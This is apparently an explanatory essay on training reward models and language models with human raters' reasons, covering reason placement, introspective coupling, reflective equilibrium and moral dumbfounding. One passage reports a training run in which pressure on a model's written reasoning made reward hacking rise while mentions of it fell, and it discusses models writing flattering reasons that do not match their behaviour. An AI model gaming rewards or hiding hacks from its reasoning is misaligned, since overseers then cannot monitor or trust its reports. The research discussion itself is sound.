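Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, built their training data from such tests. In one task, a multiple-choice question came with a hint suggesting an answer. The researchers ran a language model with and without the hint and recorded whether its answer changed. They then trained the model to predict, when asked, whether removing the hint would change its answer. The other tasks covered judgments of people's behaviour in personal stories and refusals of requests. In these, the researchers varied a description of the user or the story's point of view instead of a hint.

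Training on explanations can change how a model answers, so the recorded explanations may become outdated. For example, a model that used to follow a hint may stop doing so. Guo and colleagues limited these changes by penalizing answers that departed from the original model's, but some changes remained. When a recorded explanation no longer fit the model's behaviour, the model's own explanation matched the new behaviour in 79%, 82% and 63% of cases on the three tasks. The model had apparently learned to describe its current behaviour instead of repeating its training data, an effect Guo and colleagues call introspective coupling.

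They also found signs of it inside the model. When they copied internal activity from one question to another, the changes that shifted the answer tended to shift the explanation too. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.53 in a model trained without the penalty. That second model's behaviour had changed more, and its explanations matched the original model's behaviour better than they matched its own.

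Coupling also depended on how well the training explanations fitted the model. In one experiment, the researchers kept replacing a fixed share of the explanations with random wrong ones. Coupling appeared when at least 70% were right about the model's current behaviour and collapsed when 60% or fewer were. This threshold may not be general. In another experiment, coupling still appeared when all the explanations came from a different company's model, whose explanations had agreed with the original model's in only 53% of cases, but the accuracy of the trained model's explanations fell from 88% to 69%.

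These explanations described a model's behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show what effect human reasons would have. If raters say they chose for accuracy but a model trained on their labels chooses by length, their reasons may not match its behaviour well enough to teach it to report that behaviour correctly, and it might repeat that it chose for accuracy.

The experiment also doesn't settle the third premise, that a model adopts the criterion given in a reason. Guo and colleagues deliberately kept the model's behaviour near its starting point and found that its explanations followed the behaviour. A developer who trains on raters' reasons usually wants the behaviour to follow the explanations instead. A reward model whose explanations accurately cited length would be easier to correct, but it would still prefer long answers.

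Rewarding or penalizing what a model writes can even make its words stop matching its behaviour. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that was not part of any production model. The training put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Google measured how this affected reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended.

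During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The model left 11.2% of its hacks unmentioned at the start and 36.4% at the end. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the model's reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

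The same could happen with human reasons. Suppose a developer rewards a model for citing accuracy because raters cite it. The model can earn that reward by writing about accuracy while still choosing by length. Wang and colleagues' rationale consistency would not reveal this, since it only compares written reasons. But their combined reward also improved the model's verdicts, so that training changed more than the wording. A developer could find out how much more by correcting the faults the model names and checking whether its verdicts change.

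### Training on early and late reasons for the same judgments

None of these experiments compares a model trained on reasons people gave before making choices with one trained on reasons the same people gave afterwards for the same choices. Lampinen and colleagues used the most similar design. In some of their tasks, agents learned to predict one explanation before they chose an object and another afterwards. The early explanation described the object in front of the agent, and the late one gave the features that made its choice right or wrong. They report that the two kinds of explanation had complementary benefits. But a program generated both from the true state of the task, so neither could contain the errors people make when explaining themselves.

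In a direct test, raters would think aloud while comparing the confounded pairs and write a comment after each choice. The researcher would train one reward model on the labels and the spoken reasons, another on the same labels and the written comments, and a third on the labels alone. Think-aloud transcripts are long and untidy, so the researcher should reduce both kinds of reason to the same short list of criteria before training. Otherwise, a difference between the models might reflect how the reasons were worded rather than when they were given.

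All three models would then predict choices between short right answers and long wrong ones, and the researcher would compare their predictions with the raters' choices. Suppose the raters choose the short right answer 40% of the time. If they name accuracy in half of their early reasons and 85% of their later comments, the simple two-feature model predicts 50% from the early reasons and 80% from the comments, so it is off by 10 points with the early reasons and 40 with the comments. If both models trained with reasons instead made the same predictions as the one trained on labels alone, the reasons would have had no effect, regardless of when raters gave them.

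The raters should make these final choices in silence. If talking changes how people choose, a model trained on their spoken reasons could predict their choices well when they talk and badly when they don't.

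## Placing the reason before or after the answer in training text

A developer who trains a language model on answers and reasons has to decide which comes first in the text. In several experiments, small models answered more accurately when the reason came after the answer. These experiments varied where machine-written reasons appeared in the text, not when anyone gave a reason, so they do not show that it is better to collect reasons after people choose.

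### The two formats

Suppose a developer is training a model to judge pairs of answers, and the Suez rater has preferred the first answer. Her reason can go on either side of her verdict:

| Format | Text the model learns to write |
|---|---|
| Reason first | The second answer has the wrong date. The first answer is better. |
| Answer first | The first answer is better. The second answer has the wrong date. |

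A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. In the reason-first format, the verdict therefore depends on the reason the model has just written, including any mistake in it. In the answer-first format, the model gives its verdict before the reason, so the reason can affect the verdict only through training. Learning to predict reasons changes the weights that the model also uses to produce verdicts.

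Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling Reasoning Ability from Large Language Models with Adaptive Thinking*, write the difference as two products. For a question x, a reason r and an answer y, training raises one of these:

Reason first: P(r | x) × P(y | x, r)

Answer first: P(y | x) × P(r | x, y)

Both products equal P(r, y | x), the probability of the reason and the answer together. A model that had learned these probabilities perfectly, and wrote by sampling from them, would give each answer as often in one format as in the other. Any difference in practice comes from how well a real model learns each factor. For example, errors in a small model's reasons will carry over to its answers only if the reasons come first.

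Putting the reason first doesn't guarantee that the answer depends on it much. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) describes a test of a model trained to write medical reasoning before choosing one of four options. When made to answer before writing any reasoning, the model already gave an average probability of 0.64 to the option it would eventually choose, compared with 0.75 before training. Its probability for that option also dipped further while it reasoned. The researchers concluded that it was not simply picking an option and then writing a justification.

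### Scrambled reasons

In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) trained three small models (GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B) on three sets of multiple-choice questions, with reasons written by a larger model that had been given the correct answers. In all nine combinations of model and question set, the small models scored higher when the reason came after the answer than when it came before, by between 0.6 and 9 percentage points.

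They then scrambled the words of each reason. One question is whether a nerd or a bodybuilder can probably pitch a baseball faster, and the reason given is that bodybuilders tend to be stronger. The scrambled version still mentions bodybuilders, nerds and strength, but doesn't indicate who is stronger. The table shows GPT-2's accuracy.

| Training text | Everyday knowledge | Elementary science | Comparing quantities |
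|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 63.1% | 60.2% | 59.1% |
| Reason, then answer | 67.2% | 69.7% | 66.3% |
| Answer, then reason | 70.9% | 70.3% | 71.0% |
| Scrambled reason, then answer | 34.6% | 41.6% | 32.9% |
| Answer, then scrambled reason | 69.6% | 70.2% | 70.6% |

Across all three models, scrambling a reason that came after the answer never lowered accuracy by more than 3 points. Scrambling one that came before the answer lowered accuracy drastically, though perhaps partly because the model had to produce a string of jumbled words before it could answer. The questions about quantities have two options, so GPT-2's 32.9% is worse than guessing, and it probably often failed to give a usable answer. Similarly, when Wadhwa and colleagues replaced most of the words in the reasons with a blank marker, models trained with the reason first often wrote markers until they ran out of space.

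The words did have to be relevant. About 15 key words from each reason, selected by how strongly they influenced a model's answer, worked as well as the full text. Fifteen words that only resembled the correct answer gave little or no benefit. Wadhwa and colleagues also paid people to pick out the words needed to answer the questions about quantities. Training on those words raised GPT-2's accuracy to 67.1%, higher than training without reasons but lower than training on full ones, so people apparently missed some of the words that helped.

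Training on irrelevant text can reduce a model's accuracy even when the text follows the answer. Singh, Challagundla and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Distillation*, trained a small model on about 900 questions about film clips. It answered 30.3% of test questions correctly before training, 36.3% after training on answers alone, and 38.3% when each answer was followed by a short reason. With unrelated text in place of the reasons, it scored 28.0%, lower than before training. Putting the reasons first made the model worse and biased it towards the last option.

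These results show why a developer can't conclude from higher accuracy that a model has learned a rater's criterion. Suppose one rater says she chose an answer "for its accuracy, not its length" and another says "for its length, not its accuracy". The two comments name opposite criteria but use the same words, so scrambling the words would make them indistinguishable. If scrambled reasons help a model as much as intact ones, the improvement doesn't depend on anything that only word order conveys, such as which feature decided the choice.

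A comment like "wrong date" would keep its meaning if its words were scrambled, so models may still learn a criterion from reasons that come last. Ordinary multiple-choice scores don't show which criterion a model has learned, so to find out, a developer would have to test it on cases where the possible criteria conflict, as Lampinen and colleagues did with colour, shape and texture.

### Where answering first helps and where it doesn't

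Chen and colleagues compared the formats on 12 tasks with two other small models. Each model scored higher with the answer first on nine tasks, lower on two and the same on one. On questions about everyday knowledge, for example, GPT2-Large scored 56.4% with the answer first and 35.0% with the reason first. The exceptions were mostly arithmetic tasks, where a model may need to work through intermediate steps. But on some of those tasks all the scores were below 10%, so the differences there amount to only a few problems.

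Chen and colleagues then added a component that reads the question and steers the model towards one of the two orders. To train it, they trained a separate model on each format and labelled every question with the format whose model better predicted the reference text. The combined system was best or tied for best on all 12 tasks with both models. It usually answered directly when the question was simple, such as whether sandals are safe in snow, and reasoned first when the question needed several facts.

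Asking a model for a reason can also change the answer it gives beforehand, without any training. In *Post-Reasoning*, Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) told 13 models to answer immediately and then justify the answer. This improved accuracy in 85% of 117 combinations of model and test, compared with asking for the answer alone. Some of the largest relative gains were in cases where accuracy had been very low, such as a small Llama model that improved from 4.4% to 10.7% on one set of competition mathematics problems.

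The model wrote the justification after the answer, so the justification cannot have caused these gains. But the instruction to write one was already in the prompt, and Sin and colleagues suggest that a model prepares for the text it will have to write next. Asking for a summary or a confidence rating after the answer helped less than asking for a justification. People's choices can also change when they know they will have to explain them, though the cause may be quite different.

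They also trained ten of the models on justifications for about 3,500 mathematics problems. The text included the correct answer, but training penalized only errors in predicting the justification that followed. The trained models did better than direct answering in 91% of the combinations tested. One model scored 45.2% on graduate-level science questions after training on justifications it had written itself, and 36.4% after training on a stronger model's. If models generally learn best from text in their own style, human reasons may be less effective as training data, whether people give them in the moment or reconstruct them later.

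Sin and colleagues cite two projects on visual tasks in which training with the answer before the reason did worse than training without reasons. In one, *Aux-Think* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a model had to follow written directions through simulated buildings. The table shows how often it reached its destination.

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Actions only | 35.1% |
| Reason, then action | 11.4% |
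| Action, then reason | 29.0% |
| Actions and reasons as separate tasks | 41.3% |

The model had learned its reasons only from correct routes, so it had never learned to describe where it was after a wrong turn, and a false description could lead to another wrong turn. *Aux-Think* suggests that having to write an explanation afterwards also interfered with choosing the action. The method in the last row avoids both problems because the model practised writing reasons during training but wrote none while navigating. A developer can therefore train a model to produce reasons separately, instead of before or after the answer, much as the robot's reward model predicted tags with a separate output.

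### Training on accounts of finished attempts

In most of these experiments, the reasons accompanied a correct answer. Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, instead trained a model on explanations of its own attempts, including failed ones. The model tried to fix a software bug, then wrote about an assumption or decision that had mattered, the evidence for or against it, and any correction. They trained the model to predict those explanations, but not to repeat the actions described in them. The model did not see its old explanations when it tried to fix new bugs.

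After 20 rounds of training, the model fixed 49.2% of the bugs in a standard test set, up from 44.2%. A version trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, reached 48.0% after 40 rounds. Telling the model whether its fix had passed the final tests made no difference, perhaps because it could already learn a lot from tests it had run itself.

By the definition used here, all of these accounts are reasons reconstructed later. They improved the model's later work, but they aren't necessarily true. An account might wrongly attribute a failure to a misread error message and still lead the model to read error messages more carefully. Light and colleagues warn that such accounts can reinforce mistaken explanations, and that nobody should treat them as faithful reports of the model's reasoning.

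The model's behaviour also depended on what the accounts emphasized. When the researchers asked the model to consider how it could have solved a problem more directly, its later attempts were 11.7% shorter. This gives some support to the third premise, that a model adopts the criterion given in a reason. It also means an account can shape later behaviour even if it explains the earlier behaviour incorrectly.

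### Order in the text and time of writing

An experiment can separate the position of a reason from the circumstances in which it was written. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) always placed the reasoning before the answer. They had a model solve 935 mathematics problems twice, once seeing only the problem and once also seeing the correct answer, which its reasoning had to reach. They kept only solutions with the correct final answer, then trained a separate copy of the model on each set.

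The copy trained on reasoning written without the answer scored 95.1% on a test of competition problems, about the same as the original model, while the other copy scored 78.9%. On harder olympiad problems, they scored 71.7% and 44.4%. Both sets of training text had the same format and correct answers, so a developer who checked only those things would have missed the problem.

Most of the harm came from the instruction to argue towards the answer. When the model saw the answer but had to derive the solution before stating it, the trained copy scored 90.7%. With two neutral instructions, it scored 93.7% and 94.3%. Solutions that stated the answer early were especially damaging. Lee and colleagues took the solutions that stated it in the first fifth of the reasoning and deleted the line where it first appeared. The copy trained on the edited solutions scored 88.8%, compared with 64.2% for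 the unedited ones.

Reasoning may still depend on the answer after the answer is removed from its wording. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, found that telling a model to avoid the answer made its reasoning share fewer words with the answer but depend on it more in other ways, because the model had to keep track of the answer to avoid it. Similarly, if a developer deletes the verdict from a rater's comment and moves the comment before the label, the comment may still be an argument for a choice already made.

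This complicates the earlier comparisons of format, because Wadhwa, Chen, Singh and their colleagues all used reasons from models that had been told the answer. Such reasons may work especially badly when placed first, so the reason-first format might have done better with reasons written before the answer was known.

But Lee and colleagues found no penalty on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science, which resemble most of the questions Wadhwa and colleagues used. Choosing the better of two answers is also more like answering a multiple-choice question than deriving a solution, so the large losses in mathematics may not carry over to preference data. A rater explaining her own choice also has a different task from a model told to reach an answer it was given, although instructions to "justify the ranking" make the two tasks more alike.

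### Separating position from time with human reasons

None of these experiments shows that developers should collect human reasons later. The test proposed above, which trains one reward model on raters' spoken reasons and another on the same raters' later comments, would show the effect of timing. To separate that from position, a developer could put each kind of reason both before and after the label. She would train four models on the same labels and again test them on pairs where accuracy and length conflict:

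| | Reason before the label | Reason after the label |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken while deciding | Model 1 | Model 2 |
| Written after choosing | Model 3 | Model 4 |

Comparing the columns shows the effect of the reason's position, and comparing the rows shows the effect of when raters gave their reasons. If models 2 and 4 performed about equally well and both did better than models 1 and 3, the developer should put reasons last in the training text but would have no grounds for collecting them late.

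A rater who has just said "wrong date" aloud may repeat it in her comment, which would make the early and late reasons look more alike than they normally are. The developer could have a second group write comments without thinking aloud first, but this group's labels might differ because talking can change a choice. Using only the pairs on which both groups chose the same answer would reduce this problem, though two people can choose the same answer for different reasons.

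## The criterion a person used and the criterion they endorse

The skimming rater makes it hard to accept the fourth premise, that a model should adopt the criterion that drove the judgment. If she picks an answer for its length but writes that she chose it for its accuracy, she is wrong about the cause, but accuracy is the standard she endorses. If she had talked while choosing, she might have said "this one looks more thorough". That is closer to the actual cause, but a model would learn a worse criterion from it.

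### Reasons to learn what decided the choice

A developer who wants to predict people's choices needs to know what drives those choices. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, oppose training AI to match observed human behaviour, but they acknowledge that good prediction is often the whole point of machine learning. If the rater judges another thousand pairs tomorrow, a model that has learned her taste for length will predict her labels better than one that has learned from her comments to favour accuracy.

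Knowing the deciding criterion also helps a developer correct for it. A developer who knows that length sways the rater can trim the answers to similar lengths, or have someone recheck the pairs in which the longer answer won. If the rater's comment cites accuracy instead, the developer can't tell from it that anything needs fixing.

Training on the standards that raters say they hold also rewards them for describing themselves flatteringly. A careless rater who describes her choices in admirable terms would influence training as much as a careful one.

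These are good reasons to find out which criterion decided a choice, but a model need not adopt that criterion. A developer who trims the answers has already concluded that length shouldn't count, and can't have learned that from the rater's choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a more general result by Armstrong and Mindermann. The same behaviour is consistent with someone who wants accuracy and makes mistakes, someone who wants length, and even someone trying to get the opposite of what she wants. Favouring simpler explanations does not rule out the absurd ones. A developer therefore needs a standard from outside the rater's choices to call her taste for length a bias.

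### Reasons to learn what the rater endorses

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers should have been aiming at the criterion a rater endorses all along. People form preferences from their values and reasons, so a preference is not the most basic fact about what someone wants. Developers also usually ask raters which answer is more helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than which one they personally enjoy, so a rater's reply is her estimate of how well each answer meets that standard. On this view, if she chose an answer for its length, her label is a measurement error, and a model that reproduces the label has learned that error.

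Some psychologists deny that reasons usually cause what people do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also respond to the evidence on confabulation, arguing that reasons can still justify an action and that an AI system could learn to act on the justification. The skimming rater's comment would then be useful even though it misstates why she chose as she did.

This works only if the reason supports the choice. In the Suez pair it does, because the long answer has the right date. But if the long answer had the wrong date and she had still picked it and praised its accuracy, a model trained on that label and comment would learn to call a false answer accurate. So a developer who wants to use later reasons as justifications has to check them against the answers.

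Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not treat the rater's judgment as final either, because someone may, on reflection, endorse a standard that would harm others, or one that she adopted only because she had few options. They propose aligning an AI system with standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and having everyone with a stake in the system help negotiate them. Under this proposal, one rater's endorsement is evidence about the right standard, and other people can dispute it.

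Rodemann and colleagues reach a similar position from statistics. They distinguish empirical alignment, which trains a system to match what people do, from prescriptive alignment, which trains it to follow rules people have agreed on in advance. They argue that people are fairly good at stating rational rules but bad at following them, and that many biases in observed behaviour do not shrink as the sample grows.

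Rodemann and colleagues' main example is transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. People accept this rule when they hear it, but many studies have found that they break it, especially when they have many options. Rodemann and colleagues think people usually break it because they lose track of the options, and that an AI system that copied these violations would not serve anyone's interests.

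An ordinary reward model can't reproduce circular preferences, because the Bradley–Terry formula it uses imposes transitivity. Suppose a rater prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 80% of the time. To match her, the model would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. If she judges each pair equally often, the best it can do is give all three answers the same score and predict 50% every time. But a rater who always prefers the longer answer never violates transitivity, because length puts answers in a consistent order. A developer can use a formal rule like transitivity to catch confusion, but not to decide whether accuracy or length should count.

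Rodemann and colleagues also compared two methods of choosing each next word when a language model, GPT2-XL, writes text. One method did better on a measure of how closely the text resembles human writing. The other did better on a measure combining two qualities specified in advance, coherence and variety, and 66% of human evaluators judged its text more coherent. This experiment shows that text can resemble human writing without being what people prefer to read. It is weaker evidence for favoring rules over observed judgments, because the evaluators' preferences are themselves observed judgments.

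### Reflective equilibrium

"Only accuracy should count" is a quick answer, and the rater might not stand by it after considering more cases. In 1971, the philosopher John Rawls proposed a method for this kind of thinking, called reflective equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a person starts with her judgments about cases and looks for principles that account for them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, she can revise either, and she continues until they agree.

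Suppose the rater starts with the principle that only accuracy should count. She tests it on the question of how builders dug the Suez Canal. One answer is a single accurate sentence, and the other is equally accurate but explains the labour and the dredging machines. She is sure the longer answer is better, so she revises her principle to put accuracy first and then as much detail as the question calls for. Among the pairs she has already labelled, she finds one in which she chose a long answer with a wrong date. The question asked only for a date, so this time she drops her earlier judgment and keeps the revised principle.

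Rawls limited this process to judgments a person makes when she is well informed, calm, and has nothing to gain from the result. A tired rater who is paid by the pair doesn't meet these conditions. In the wide version of the method, which Rawls favoured, a person also considers competing principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant facts. For example, evidence that people mistake length for thoroughness would give a rater a reason to distrust the labels she chose while skimming.

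Seeking reflective equilibrium involves reasoning about a choice after making it, and the person may end up rejecting that choice. Someone explaining a choice in a comment box normally treats it as settled and looks for support.

The method has well-known weaknesses. Two careful people can reach different equilibria, and so can one person on different days. A person who starts with bad judgments may only make them consistent. The encyclopedia cites a study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which the order and wording of cases affected professional philosophers' judgments. Neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect. Defenders reply that a person who knows about such effects can allow for them. A developer could partly correct for order effects by giving different raters the same cases in different orders.

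Some current training methods look a little like reflective equilibrium. In Constitutional AI, a model criticizes and revises its answers according to a written list of principles. Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, argues that such methods mostly lack the reverse step, in which someone changes the principles because of a firm judgment about a case. *Justice After Identity* (2026) suggests that language models could help people practice reflective equilibrium by pointing out inconsistent judgments and inventing counterexamples. It also warns that a model may settle on one moderate answer when people hold several incompatible views.

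### Skill that a person cannot explain

An expert may judge well without being able to say how. Suppose a fact-checker reads 200 quotations, half of them invented, and correctly classifies 90% of them as real or invented. She says she looks for a missing source, but a model that followed this rule would be right only 60% of the time. Her labels therefore capture much more of her skill than her stated reason does.

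The fact-checker wants to catch invented quotations and has no attachment to any particular cue, so she would presumably endorse whatever helps her catch them. That weakens what looks like a strong case for learning the deciding criterion, whatever it is. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow for such cases. They note that people can store the results of past evaluations as habits and then act without thinking about the values involved, and that the habits can still be understood in light of those values.

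A developer is entitled to trust her because they can check her record of 90%. Nobody can run the same check on a judgment about which of two poems is funnier. If experienced raters agree about the poems but can't say why, they may share a skill or a prejudice, and a developer can't tell which from their agreement alone. Pressing them for reasons could also make their judgments worse, as it apparently did for the students who analysed their reasons for liking jams.

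### A bias behind a respectable principle

Suppose another rater marks down answers that contain phrases common in Indian English, and says that those answers are less clear. She sincerely believes that answers should be clear, and almost everyone would agree, but she applies this standard in a biased way. A model trained on her labels alone may learn to avoid Indian English. If the developer adds her reasons to the training data, the model may also learn a distorted standard of clarity that treats Indian English as unclear.

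Razeghi (2026) explains in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* why it is hard to tell from preference data whether raters used the criterion they endorse. A principle such as "be helpful" rarely determines which answer is better, so someone has to interpret it, and the label doesn't record how. Razeghi cites Buyl and colleagues, who found that in a large share of preference data the stated principles either conflict or favour neither answer. A rater can then choose on other grounds and still find a principle that fits. Buyl and colleagues call the result "alignment-washing", because the data appear to follow the principles even though the raters' discretion settled many of the cases.

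Razeghi recommends recording why one principle overrode another so that others can review the decision. That would help when raters openly disagree about priorities. It would help less with the rater who dislikes Indian English, because she would sincerely record that she had put clarity first.

To catch the rater's bias toward American English, a developer could take an answer she rejected, rewrite it in American English without changing its content, and see whether she now prefers it. If she does, the phrasing decided her choice. She might well be dismayed to learn this and want to change her labels. The developer would need to know what decided her choices before anyone could correctly apply the standard she endorses.

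Adding more raters won't necessarily help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that if most annotators are insensitive to some form of discrimination, a system trained on their combined judgments will be too. They suggest giving more weight to the people most affected by the harm, who also tend to know more about it.

### Moral judgments that outlast their reasons

Moral dumbfounding is maintaining that something is wrong without being able to give a reason. Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy described it in an unpublished 2000 study of 30 people. In their best-known story, a college-age brother and sister sleep together once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most participants said this was wrong. An interviewer then challenged their reasons, for instance by pointing out that contraception ruled out inbreeding. According to *The curious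 tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015), 20% of participants approved at the start and 32% at the end, which suggests that up to 68% were dumbfounded.

If people keep a judgment after losing their reason for it, the reason probably didn't decide the judgment. The interviewer's challenge resembles correcting the date in a Suez answer to see whether the rater changes her choice. But the challenge works as a test only if the person believes the correction. Royzman and colleagues found that participants tended not to believe the story's claim that the siblings' relationship would survive unharmed. Some may have stopped mentioning harm because the interviewer had already dismissed it. When they accounted for participants' beliefs about harm and moral standards, Royzman and colleagues' estimate of dumbfounding fell to about zero.

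Other researchers have found it more often, though well below 68%. *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017) repeated the interviews with four stories. People admitted they had no reason 17% of the time, and only declared that the act was wrong 9% of the time. When people answered on a computer and could select a statement admitting they had no reason, 20% of a college sample and 16% of an online sample selected it.

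In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used the computer version with students in China, a sample of Indians, and people mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. The share who chose "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason" ranged from 8.7%, for a man who breaks a promise to his dying mother, to 38.2%, for a laboratory assistant who eats flesh from a discarded corpse. McHugh and colleagues also dispute the estimate of zero by Royzman and colleagues, who had excluded people who endorsed a reason when the researchers offered them one. By McHugh and colleagues' count, this rule had a false exclusion rate of 50%, compared with less than 10% for a stricter rule of their own. Under the stricter rule, the story of the siblings dumbfounded 17% to 19% of people.

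Dumbfounding seems to be real but uncommon. Participants who said they had a reason may have thought of it only when challenged, so the low rates don't show that everyone else gave their true reasons. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* suggests how a person could come to have no reason. People learn that a taboo act is wrong by seeing others express disgust and change the subject, so they may never hear anyone discuss why.

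In such cases, a stated reason can be worse for a developer than no reason. Say a person condemns the siblings and cites the risk of inbreeding. A model that applies her reason will classify the story as acceptable when contraception removes that risk, though she still condemns it. A model trained on her judgment alone would at least get this case right.

Whether the model should share her judgment is a separate question. She might give it up once she sees that she can't support it, or discount it after learning that it comes from an evolved emotional reaction, as the philosopher Peter Singer recommends for some moral judgments. She might also keep it. Rawls treated firm convictions as provisional fixed points, and a person can reasonably be surer that an act is wrong than of any principle that would explain why. The experiments show how people respond when someone refutes their reasons,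 but not which response is right.

### Keeping the two kinds of reason apart

A developer doesn't have to make one comment box serve both purposes. They can collect evidence about what decided a choice and what should have decided it separately, and use each for something different. For the skimming rater, the records might look like this:

| Evidence | What the developer finds | Use |
|---|---|---|
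| Her choices when the developer varies accuracy and length separately | She often prefers a long wrong answer to a short right one | Predicting her labels and detecting bias |
| Her answer to "Why did you choose this one?" | "It was more accurate" | Suggesting features to vary next |
| Her answer to "What should decide a question like this?" | "Accuracy, then as much detail as the question needs" | Setting the standard for training and rechecking labels |

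Suppose her choices fit a weight of 0.5 on accuracy and 1.5 on length. A model with these weights scores a long wrong answer above a short right one. Before using the model to train a language model on questions about dates, the developer could set the weight on length to zero. The adjusted model would score the right answer 0.5 points higher and so rank the two correctly, but it would predict only a 62% probability that the right answer is preferred.

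The correction works because her choices contained some information about accuracy. If she had chosen on length alone, with a weight of 0 on accuracy and 2 on length, removing the effect of length would leave no information about her preferences. The developer would know what the rater endorses but have no labels that reflect it, and would need to collect new ones.

With separate records, a developer still has to choose which criterion a reward model should follow. When accuracy and length conflict, the model's score has to favour one of them. The developer can avoid this choice only by building two models, one to predict raters' judgments and another to train the AI system.

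Later reasons are also an unreliable source of standards. When the rater wrote "accuracy", she was explaining why she had chosen a response, and her explanation was false. It matched the standard she endorses only because plausible reasons are often respectable. She could just as easily have written that the response had a friendly tone, which neither decided her choice nor should have. A later reason counts as a considered standard only if someone asked her what should matter and she had time to think about it.

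Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give an example of how users' answers can depend on which question they are asked. Most users might say they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted short stories. But the same users might say no if asked whether a model should do this, given the law and other people's rights. A developer who recorded the first answer as a judgment about what the model should do would have misunderstood it.

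General questions also have a weakness, because people may answer them by reciting an official rule. The doctors Backlund studied could state the guidelines on cholesterol drugs but departed from them for particular patients, sometimes perhaps with good reason. A developer should therefore ask raters what should count both in general and in specific cases, and let them revise their principles when their answers conflict.

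It also matters when the developer asks a rater which standard she endorses. Right after choosing, she may favour whichever standard supports her choice, and arguing for a position can change what she believes, as seemed to happen to people who defended falsified political answers. It would be safer to ask her about pairs she hasn't judged yet, then apply her standard to her old labels. If she really puts accuracy first, she should be willing to reverse a label when she learns that the long answer she chose gives the wrong date.
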